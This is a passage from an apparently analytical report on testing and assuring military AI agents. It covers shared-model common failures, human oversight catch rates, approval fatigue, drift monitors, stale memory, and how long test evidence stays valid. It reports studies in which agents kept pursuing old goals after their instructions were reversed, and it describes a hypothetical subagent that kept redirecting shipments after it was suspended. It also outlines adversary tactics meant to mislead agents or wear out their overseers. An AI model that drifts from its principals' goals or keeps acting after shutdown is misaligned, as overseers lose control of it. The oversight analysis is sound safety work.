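A common cause of failure is an event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards, such as a flood that reaches both of a power station's backup generators. When several agents share a base model, that model may be the common cause.

Suppose a planning agent and a checking agent each overlook 10% of contradictions between plans. If their errors are independent, both overlook 1% of contradictions. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues described earlier, two agents with the same model failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. With that much overlap, both agents would overlook about 9.5% of contradictions, so the checker would catch only about one in 20 of those the planner missed.

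If the agents share a base model, an enemy who finds a phrase that misleads one could mislead them all, and replacing that model would change every agent at once. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend buying from different suppliers. They draw on Reid and colleagues, who list the collapse of such a monoculture among the main failures of multi-agent systems. They also draw on studies of vision and language models in which a shared base made supposedly independent decisions more alike.

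Diversity among agents helps only if their underlying models differ. Two contractors may sell different planning tools built on the same model, so a buyer has to ask which model each tool uses. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. The team should run the planner and checker on the same difficult scenarios, count how often both fail, and use that count in the assurance case, since different company names are weak evidence of independence. A second model also means more configurations to test, which may be worthwhile for a checker but excessive for a subagent that formats reports.

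### Who owns a coalition's case

These problems become harder when the agents belong to different countries. When another nation's system joins a coalition's orchestrating system, it brings its own rules and chain of authority and changes who exchanges information with whom, though engineers may treat this as a routine integration. Richard and colleagues observe that the old boundary of the system also marked what each nation was answerable for. Once the new system joins, that boundary is out of date, and perhaps no national authority decided to move it.

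Secrecy makes the evidence hard to share. One nation's agent might report that tanks are probably in the wood but withhold the source. An ally's officers then can't tell whether this confirms their own report or comes from the same source. Their testers may also lack access to the first agent's memory, model or past failures.

Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of 14 faults covers only part of this, because it comes from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate catalogue for agents that act for different principals and keep private information. Some of its failure modes, such as failing to discover that another agent has a needed capability, are missing from the older catalogue, so a coalition that injected only those 14 faults would not test for them.

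Each nation can be responsible for its own agent's assurance case, but someone must also be responsible for the claim about the combined system. A lead nation could take this on if the others made specific promises about their agents, such as that every report carries a time and a label marking it as an observation or an inference. The lead nation could test those promises at the interface without seeing inside the agents. However, it would still be accepting risk on behalf of soldiers it doesn't command, which its allies may refuse to allow. A joint board avoids that objection but may take weeks to reopen a case after a change that took an afternoon.

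A third option is for each nation to treat its allies' agents as outside sources and argue only that its own headquarters can use their reports safely. This is the easiest arrangement to agree on, and it respects each nation's chain of authority. However, it leaves nobody responsible for noticing if one nation's strike plan and another's supply plan put the same brigade on opposite banks of a river. If the coalition chooses this arrangement, human liaison officers should continue to merge the plans until someone accepts responsibility for the combined system.

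## Human supervision as something to be shown

The claim about the allocation agent allows six bad proposals in 30 days, counted before an officer sees them. If officers at one headquarters catch 80% of these and officers at another catch 30%, an average of 1.2 will get through at the first and 4.2 at the second. Both headquarters could truthfully say that a person approves every move, but the second would strip the main effort's screen three and a half times as often.

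To take credit for the officer's approval, a programme therefore needs a separate claim with its own threshold, such as officers catching at least 80% of the proposals that would remove the screen without a warning. Richard and colleagues say that agents strain supervision, among other things, but don't assess whether anyone can show that supervision works. How well it works depends on both the operator and the system, so the evidence has to come from experiments on people, which the testing practices in their review don't include. The experimenters also need to know first how the agent behaves, because they can't tell whether an officer trusts it too much without knowing how reliable it is.

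### What an officer needs to catch a mistake

Richard and colleagues, drawing on human factors research, say that operators need a usable understanding of the system, awareness of the situation, authority to intervene, enough time, and a manageable load. A Social Science Research Council primer, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly lists knowledge, observation, control, and timely intervention.

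An officer who understands that the agent takes unit tasks from the planning database can guess that it will make mistakes when the database is out of date. This understanding becomes outdated as the agent accumulates memory or gets a new model, so one training course isn't enough. Explanations from the agent are of limited help. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that they can increase over-reliance if they mainly make the answer sound more plausible.

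Officers become less aware of the situation because the agent does the work that used to keep them informed. To allocate forces by hand, an officer had to find out where each unit was and why. When reviewing proposals instead, the officer learns mostly what is in them, and may not learn about a screening task that a proposal leaves out.

Authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, the person is only being notified and has no control. If the allocation agent told a unit to expect a move while the proposal was still awaiting approval, the unit might have packed up its observation posts by the time the officer rejected it.

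The last two conditions get worse together. The agent determines how many proposals arrive, regardless of staff size, and it proposes most when the situation changes fastest. Suppose 40 proposals arrive in one hour and each needs two minutes. One officer can clear 30, so they must hurry or leave ten waiting. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an opinion piece from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that part of a commander's value is the ability to adjust the pace of decisions. A staff that must keep up with the agent's queue has lost some of that ability.

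### Experiments with software agents

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee agents that operated live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how people delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. The strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected it once it was visible. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in successful intervention.

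A headquarters could have officers list, before each day's run, the units that must stay where they are. That might well reduce the number of bad proposals, but it wouldn't support a claim that officers catch the ones that remain.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work to measure directly how often people caught them. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each, which the agent carried out. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed a set of checks that the participants could run, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functions.

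Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average is an unreliable guide to any particular error. Participants also judged their own performance poorly. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Skill in the underlying work seemed to help. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in a headquarters, an officer's knowledge of force allocation is better evidence that the officer can supervise the agent than months of using the tool.

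Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that they would have caught more defects by reviewing more slowly.

The effect of a visible failure also seemed to fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop is still a concern for an agent that would typically make hundreds of sound proposals between two bad ones.

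Other studies of software work suggest how people decide what to check. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and people tended to oversee the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. About 70% said they paid close attention to permission requests, but Dissanayake and colleagues give good reason to doubt such self-reports. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as guarantees that code was correct. A staff officer might likewise assume that a proposal without a warning can't involve a screening unit.

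A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

None of the participants in these experiments were staff officers, and a programming task has no enemy or casualties. Officers may take more care because the stakes are higher, or less because they are tired and have 200 proposals to read. The experiments can't show which, so a programme has to measure how carefully its own officers review proposals.

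### Older results from cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists studied these problems long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one missed about 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

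Constant reliability can make people worse at monitoring an automated system. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to watch such a system while doing two other tasks by hand. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability detected about 82%. An agent that nearly always makes sound proposals seems more like the system with constant reliability.

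Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine performance but reduced awareness and made people worse at recovering from failures. People who only monitor a system tend to notice a failure later, and then need time to work out what is going on before they can act.

In a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at once, redirecting them in flight. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness dropped significantly. The researchers suggested that performance falls once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. At two minutes per proposal, reviewing the agent's daily output would keep one officer busy for 83% of an eight-hour shift. Redirecting missiles and reviewing staff proposals are too different for 70% to be a firm limit, but the result is a reason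 to test the cell with two officers on duty as well as one.

### Why the catch rate depends on the agent's errors

The calculation at the start of this section multiplies the agent's error rate by the officers' catch rate, with each measured separately and one catch rate used for all six bad proposals. The result can be badly wrong for two reasons.

The first is that the agent and the officer may rely on the same information. Suppose three of the six bad proposals move a unit whose screening task is clearly visible on the officer's display, and officers catch all three. The other three move a unit whose task is missing from the database, and officers catch one in ten of those. Officers then catch 55% of the bad proposals overall and let through 2.7 of the six on average.

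The team then fixes the three obvious errors. Applying the old 55% catch rate to the remaining three would predict that 1.35 get through, but 2.7 still do. The agent's error rate has halved, but the main effort is no safer because the team fixed only errors that officers were already catching.

The second reason is that officers respond to the agent's record. If bad proposals fell from six to three, but officers trusted the agent more and caught 30% instead of 80%, more would get through (2.1 instead of 1.2) even though the agent had improved. Fewer would get through than before only if officers still caught more than 60%. A programme therefore has to measure the catch rate again after any large improvement in the agent, as well as after any decline.

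### Evidence that officers catch mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from seeded errors, which are bad proposals that testers insert on purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and how well people recover the situation. Testers can use seeded errors to measure all five, because they know what went wrong and when.

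If officers catch all of 14 independent seeded errors, the result supports a catch rate above 80% at 95% confidence. If they miss one, they need to catch 21 of 22 for the same result. These numbers are manageable, but they are based on the assumption that all errors are equally hard to catch. Given the range from 8% to 75% among programming tasks, the testers should set a separate target for each important kind of error, such as an outdated task, a missing task, and two moves that remove the screen only in combination.

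Deciding how often to insert the seeded errors is harder. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The allocation agent's bad proposals are rarer still, at most 0.1% of the total. At one seeded error every five days, roughly the rate the claim allows for bad proposals, inserting 14 would take 70 days, which is longer than the claim is valid. At one a day, the test would take two weeks, but bad proposals would be about six times as common as the claim allows, so officers would probably be more alert than usual.

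One solution is to keep inserting errors while the system is in use. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans of real bags, which tests the screeners and keeps them attentive. Because the insertions continue during normal work, the extra alertness is part of the safeguard and does not distort the test. In a headquarters, the control loop would have to prevent any deliberately flawed proposal that an officer approved from becoming an order.

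Testers should also record how many sound proposals the officers reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. The test should match the tempo and interruptions of a real operation, because a catch rate measured in a quiet room at ten proposals an hour doesn't support a claim about a cell that receives 40.

| Condition | Evidence that would support it | What a programme might offer instead |
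|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Officers predict which scenarios will mislead the agent | Attendance at a training course |
| Awareness | Officers name the screening units when testers pause the exercise and blank the screens | An up-to-date map on the screen |
| Authority | Rejections that took effect before any unit moved | A reject button |
| Time | The time officers need to find a seeded error, compared with the time available in the busiest hour | Average review time over a month |
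| Load | Catch rates at 10, 20 and 40 proposals an hour | Officers' reports that they are coping |

A high approval rate is poor evidence of whether an officer is reviewing proposals carefully. An officer who rejected only the six bad proposals among the month's 6,000 would have an approval rate of 99.9%, and one who approved them all without reading any would have a rate of 100%. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, and that a system whose recommendations almost always go through has in effect taken over the decision.

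They recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. A reason such as "screening the main effort until 09:00" shows that the officer knew something the agent had missed, while "not now" shows very little. But if only rejections require a reason, approval becomes the easier choice for a tired officer, so the headquarters could also ask for a one-line reason on a random sample of approvals.

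Asking officers to approve fewer proposals might help more. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, because people who get used to confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. In the example, 60 proposals a month involve a screening unit. If only those went to an officer, at two a day, the officer could spend 20 minutes on each and telephone the unit.

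But something has to pick out those 60. A filter that uses the planning database would have the same gap as the warning rule, which misses any unit whose screening task isn't recorded. Officers would still have to check a sample of the rest. An enemy may also try to wear the officers out with false readiness reports, which could trigger a flood of harmless proposals just before an attack. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this kind of approval fatigue.

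### The Control Quality Score

*The Controllability Trap*, a 2026 paper on military AI agents, proposes tracking human control continuously while an agent is in service. Its framework covers six ways control over an agent can fail, with measures to prevent, detect and correct them, and divides the responsibilities among five institutional actors. The central element is the Control Quality Score, which combines several measurements of human control into a single figure in real time. The response becomes stronger as the score falls, so a headquarters might first slow the allocation agent's proposals and then stop them.

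This improves on recording whether an officer was present, because control can weaken over a single night shift. If a combined score averages its components, however, ample time per proposal could compensate for an officer who has no idea which units are screening. Letting the lowest component set the score would avoid this but trigger more frequent alarms.

More importantly, the paper doesn't show that officers miss fewer errors when the score is high. Its worked scenario only illustrates how a force might apply the framework. A team could test the score by planting errors in proposals at different scores and comparing how many the officers catch. Without such a test, the score could reasonably serve as an alarm, but it shouldn't count as evidence that officers catch 80% of bad proposals.

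### The hearing and the Minab strike

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. This testimony about AI in targeting carries less weight than an investigation's finding about a particular strike.

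The strike most often cited in this debate took place on 28 February, at the start of the US war with Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound.

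A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and judged this lapse to be worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report isn't binding.

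The detailed account of AI's part comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg in a story the Los Angeles Times also published. They said the site still had its old military classification when staff entered it into Maven Smart System, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed pressure to finalise targets quickly and cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

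Palantir disputes the part about its software. It says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The podcast hosts Paro and Yirak (2026) report in *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* that in late November the Pentagon had not yet released its review, and that Palantir's technology chief had called the published account inaccurate.

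Little is therefore established about AI's role. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command publicly confirmed in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. The claims that Maven recommended the school and that over-reliance on it contributed to the strike remain allegations by unnamed officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack. There is also no published finding on whether a person checked this particular target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but his belief doesn't settle the question.

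If the officials are right, the staff had authority over the strike but misunderstood the system, relying on it for a check it didn't perform. Another approver with the same misunderstanding and the same outdated record wouldn't have helped much. A supervision test could look for such misunderstandings before a campaign by planting an outdated record among the targets and asking each reviewer who is responsible for noticing it.

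## Evidence that goes out of date after fielding

Armed forces usually treat a programme's test results for its agent and officers as valid until somebody declares a change, such as a software update, and then they retest. The version number tracks these declared changes, but an agent that keeps memory can behave quite differently a month later under the same version number.

### A picture handed from watch to watch

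A hypothetical agent maintains the maritime picture for a naval task group. At 02:00 on Monday, a ship's radar picks up a slow contact to the north. The agent infers from the contact's speed and position that it is a fishing boat, and stores that label. The picture passed to the officer who takes over at 04:00 does not distinguish this guess from a label that a lookout has confirmed. Because the picture shows no gap to the north, the agent sends the patrol aircraft elsewhere. By Wednesday, several watches have relied on the label, and nobody has looked at the contact.

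Richard and colleagues use this kind of handover to show how evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. The agent carries its own inferences forward without separating them from the observations. None of those inferences were in its memory when testers examined it. Yet the software hasn't changed, so no rule requires a retest, and the configuration records still describe the system that passed.

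An agent's tools, priorities and instructions can change in the same way as its memory. Another ship may join the network and give the agent a new radar to query. The agent may come to prioritise a complete picture over a correct one. Agents also summarise the earlier parts of a long session to save space, and Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that these summaries can drop standing instructions that an agent had obeyed while they were in view. An order to report every contact near the flagship could disappear this way in the middle of a watch.

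A team therefore has to record the agent's memory, tools and current instructions, as well as its version number, to identify the test article. The memory, tools and instructions may change every hour, so the team can't retest after each change. The team could wipe the memory every night, which might suit an allocation agent that can reread its orders in the morning. A nightly wipe of the maritime agent would erase the picture that the next watch needs.

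### Telling a real change from noise

Weekly counts are of little help in monitoring the failure rate because serious failures are so rare. Suppose the allocation agent's rate of bad proposals rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, which is twice the claim's limit. In a week of 1,400 proposals, the expected number of bad ones rises from 0.7 to 2.8. An alarm set at three failures would not go off in nearly half of such weeks, even if officers recognised every failure.

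Teams can instead monitor behaviour that occurs all the time, such as which sources the agent queries or how often it rereads its orders. Richard and colleagues describe monitors that split this behaviour into time windows and compare each window with a baseline. One of the statistics used for this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. If p_i is the share of queries that went to source i in the baseline, q_i is the share this week and m_i is the average of the two, then:

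D = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

D is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two periods have no source in common. If the maritime agent sent 50% of its queries to radar, 30% to aircraft and 20% to sonar in the baseline week, and now sends 20%, 30% and 50%, D is about 0.096. An unchanged agent would produce a value that high about one week in 13 with 20 queries in each week, and almost never with 200. Both estimates assume independent queries, so a team should set its alarm from the run-to-run variance it measured before fielding.

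A high value shows that the agent is behaving differently, but the new behaviour may be better. An agent looking for a submarine ought to use more sonar, so the baseline should come from a similar kind of operation.

Many monitors also update their baseline continually so that they don't raise an alarm every time the operation changes. But they can miss slow drift, because the baseline moves with it. If sonar's share rose by one percentage point a week at radar's expense, it would take 30 weeks to go from 20% to 50%. Comparing each week with the one before would give a D of about 0.0001 every time, while comparison with the original baseline would reach 0.096. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing an adaptive monitor with a fixed reference and relying on the adaptive one only for sudden changes.

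A fixed reference becomes less useful when the war enters a new phase and every week looks abnormal. Somebody then has to approve a new one. The team should run new tests before it adopts last month's logs as the reference, or it may accept a month of drift as normal.

Nobody has validated alarm thresholds for agents like these. A team can do some of this work by copying the fielded agent, planting increasingly serious faults in the copy's memory, and recording how far its behaviour shifts before it starts to mishandle screening units. The threshold should be low enough that the alarm sounds before the bad proposals begin, but not so low that it sounds every few days and people start to ignore it. The team should also keep the threshold secret, because an enemy who learned it could keep a deception just below it.

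### Finding the cause

When the alarm sounds, testers can start with the trace, the log of what the agent read and did. It might show that the agent read the "fishing boat" entry just before it sent the aircraft south. The entry may have led to that decision, but the agent may have had another reason. To check, testers can replay the recorded inputs with and without the entry. If the agent sends the aircraft north in most runs without the entry but seldom with it, the entry influenced the decision.

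This works only if testers can tell which entries are inferences and where they came from. The agent has to record both when it creates the entry, for example "inferred from radar at 02:00, unconfirmed". Richard and colleagues note that few systems do this. A ministry should require it in the contract, because the information is very hard to reconstruct later.

Stored memories that have no bearing on a task can also affect what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 professional tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance. They ran each task with no stored memories about the user's habits, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience. In one example, the agent remembers that the user skims novels and chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product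 catalogue.

For each task, Dabas and colleagues measured the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 5% to 12% with neutral memories and from 38% to 83% with biased ones. Since few settings worsened with neutral memories, the presence of memory alone explains little of the effect.

These percentages don't predict how often a fielded agent would go wrong. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, and they call the result a worst-case stress test. Some of the effect came from wording that the memories shared with the task. When they swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

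A team could easily reuse this design by running the same screening scenarios with an empty memory, a memory from an uneventful week, and a copy of the fielded agent's memory. If only the fielded memory leads to missed warnings, the team can remove parts of it until the warnings return. The cause might be, for example, a remark that the night officer dislikes long briefings, which led the agent to check fewer sources.

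Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant memories only partly fixes the problem, reducing GPT-5.4's share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where personal and professional matters were easy to tell apart. In a harder set of cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. A staff agent that lost that many relevant memories might well be more dangerous than a biased one.

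### Warranted change or drift

Even when the team knows what caused a change, it has to decide whether the change was right. Suppose the agent that coordinates several levels of headquarters lowers a northern brigade's priority for fuel. It may have read new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues point out that the two cases look the same from outside, and lower headquarters will retask their units either way. They found no accepted criterion for telling the cases apart.

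Requiring the agent to name the order or report behind each change of priority lets an officer confirm that the document is current and supports the change. Because the agent might cite a real document that did not influence it, testers should also rerun some cases without the document. If the priority still changes, something else is causing the change.

Researchers who study goal drift avoid this difficulty by fixing the correct goal in advance. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Invented news stories and emails then pushed them towards the other goal. The drift score was how much less of its budget an agent invested as instructed than in a run without the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

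With plain instructions, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to lower emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably. In a harder version, the agents had to pursue the other goal temporarily before switching back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal.

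Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. The military equivalent would be an allocation agent that leaves units on an old task after the commander's priorities have changed. A monitor that examined only the agent's proposals would miss this, because the mistake is a failure to propose a change. The team would also need to check for units whose tasks don't match any current order.

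Those models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps under the same pressure. But when the newer models were given the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second setting, an emergency room, so its size in a headquarters is unknown.

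The Pentagon wants to be able to replace the model inside an agent within 30 days of a new model's commercial release. If the new model inherits the old one's memory, a test that started with an empty memory is weak evidence of how it will behave. Changing the agent's orders may not redirect it either. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the agent's main instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one.

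### Correcting what the agent remembers

On Wednesday afternoon, the crew of a passing helicopter reports that the fishing boat is laying mines. The watch officer corrects the boat's label, but the old one has already spread to the overnight summary, a supply ship's planned route and an ally's operational picture. The agent has to recognise that the old label is no longer valid, and the correction has to reach everything that depends on that label before the supply ship arrives.

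Agents are often poor at recognising outdated entries. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested this with 400 everyday scenarios in which a new fact undermines an old one without contradicting it outright. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each system directly whether the old fact still held, then made a request that assumed it did, and finally an ordinary request that depended on it, such as planning the week's commute.

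The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the old and new facts concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time if asked directly, but challenged a request that assumed it only 30% of the time. When the connection was indirect, as with the leg and the bicycle, the figures fell to 69% and 14%.

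The agent might therefore answer correctly when an officer asks whether the contact is still a fishing boat, but give an officer who asks for a route past the fishing boat that route without correcting the outdated assumption. Testers who only question the agent about its beliefs would overestimate how safely it acts on them. The scenarios come from personal conversations, and newer models may score higher, but staff officers routinely build assumptions into their requests.

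Software that manages an agent's memory didn't solve the problem. In LightMem, one such system, a search for related entries found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that reviews old entries whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests, which are closest to staff work, the prototype still got only 32% right for direct conflicts and 43% for indirect ones.

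To correct the copies, the system needs a record of which entries came from which. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory that follows these links when new evidence replaces an entry, marks the dependent entries as no longer valid, and keeps the old ones as history. That history would help investigators establish what the officer saw on Monday night. Restoring the memory from before the mistake is simpler, but it discards whatever the agent has learned since, including three days of genuine contacts.

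A correct repair can still come too late. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to recognise that earlier understanding no longer applies. An auditor could deliberately change a fact and time how long each copy takes to update. The assurance case should report the time for the slowest copy. If four copies update in one minute and the supply ship's route takes 50, the average is about 11 minutes, but a ship 30 minutes from the mines would reach them before its route was updated.

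Withdrawing an agent's authority has the same problem. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation on screen while a subagent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. A test should therefore check the receiving systems for new orders instead of relying on the confirmation.

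### Who decides when the evidence lapses

Even with good monitoring, somebody has to decide whether the agent may stay in use. Richard and colleagues survey several mechanisms for this but leave most of the details open. The table shows one way to assign the decisions for the allocation agent.

| Mechanism | What starts a review | Who decides | If the staff still need the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
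| Evidence expiry | A date or a listed change | The theatre commander, who accepted the claim | It proposes moves only for units that an officer has confirmed by telephone aren't screening |
| Frozen comparison copy | The fielded agent and the copy disagree more than they normally do | The test team investigates and the commander decides | The staff use the frozen copy, with current orders loaded |
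| Retest triggered by behaviour | An alarm from the monitor | The test team can restrict the agent at once, but only the commander can lift the restriction | Officers allocate combat units by hand and keep the agent for support units |
| Pre-authorised changes | A change outside the approved plan | The commander approves the plan, and the test team checks each change against it | The team restores the last approved configuration |
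| Staged authority | The agent is due to gain or lose a task | A board that doesn't answer to the developers | The agent goes back one stage |

Expiry is the simplest mechanism, but it works only if the team can finish a retest before the approval runs out. The full series of 2,995 runs would take half of a 30-day approval period, so the team would normally repeat only the 29 runs on screening proposals, after checking that such proposals haven't become more common. The team should start those runs from a copy of the agent's current memory, because the memory is what has changed since the earlier tests.

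A frozen copy keeps the model, configuration and starting memory that the team tested. The team regularly gives it a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs and compares the results. Some differences are normal, because the copy has no record of recent events. Loading the current orders into the copy, but none of the fielded agent's own inferences, would make the remaining differences more informative. The copy shares any fault the agent had at the start, so matching results don't prove that either is correct. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the ministry needs a contract that keeps the old version available.

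Retesting an agent when it behaves strangely can catch changes that nobody declared. Richard and colleagues trace the idea to practice in aviation and nuclear power. But in war, an enemy might provoke strange behaviour to get the agent restricted just before an attack. This is a good reason to restrict only the affected tasks and to rehearse doing them by hand.

Pre-authorising changes reduces the number of retests. Under a 2022 US law, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future modifications, their risks and how it will test them. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the allocation agent might allow new readiness feeds in an existing format. It could also cover memory growth, if the team had tested the agent with 0, 10 and 30 days of memory. A new base model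 would reopen too many claims to fit in such a plan.

Army Cyber Command plans to widen its cyber agents' autonomy gradually, which makes it a public example of staged authority. According to MeriTalk, its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with agents for a few roles, such as data engineers, and by October had mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents. The command monitors the agents, retrains them where necessary and keeps reviewing which tasks they could do alone. In October, a person was still in the loop for every task.

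This is a sensible way to collect evidence in real conditions before relying on it. Retraining complicates it, because an agent that is retrained after earning a good record over two months is a new test article. Public accounts don't cover whether its record starts again, or what would move an agent back a stage. The command may have rules for both, but without them an agent could keep gaining authority based on its predecessors' results.

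### Waivers in wartime

Suppose the allocation agent's approval expires on the third day of an offensive. The commander will be under heavy pressure to extend it, and the reasons for doing so are fairly strong. The agent is no worse when its approval expires than it was an hour earlier, and the staff have organised their work around it. Officers who haven't allocated forces by hand for months could make more mistakes without the agent than with it.

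However, an offensive is also when the agent is most likely to have drifted from its tested state. Its memory is filling with hurried and contradictory reports, and the share of proposals involving a screening unit may have risen. The expiry date is meant for this situation, and it sets no real limit if the commander can always waive it.

Dykstra argues that a system's authority should narrow as the evidence for it thins, and that accountable people should set the rules for this in advance. This gives the commander options between full use and none. The restricted modes in the table are useful only if the staff have practised them, and the team also has to test them. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review similarly recommends that operators rehearse essential work without the AI, so that withdrawing it stays practical.

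If the commander still wants full use, a superior who isn't running the offensive should sign the waiver. It should last perhaps 72 hours, name the claims that no longer have current evidence, and leave the original expiry date on record. Five such waivers in a row would cover 15 days and about 3,000 proposals, so each renewal should be harder to get than the last. These limits depend on the expiry rule being binding. Under the Pentagon's January strategy, a board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, including an expiry date that a programme set for itself.

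## Where the argument from tests to the field breaks

The allocation agent's assurance case now includes test runs, a rule, officers and an expiry date. It still needs the step from those results to a real headquarters, which a test report may leave unstated. Written out in full, it would read:

> According to a script that compared each proposal with the scenario's orders, this copy of the agent never removed the main effort's screen without a warning in these 2,995 independent proposals in this simulated headquarters. Therefore the fielded agent will remove the screen without a warning in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its proposals.

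Richard and colleagues say that test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that the test article, the test conditions, the points sampled, and the measures used match operational reality.

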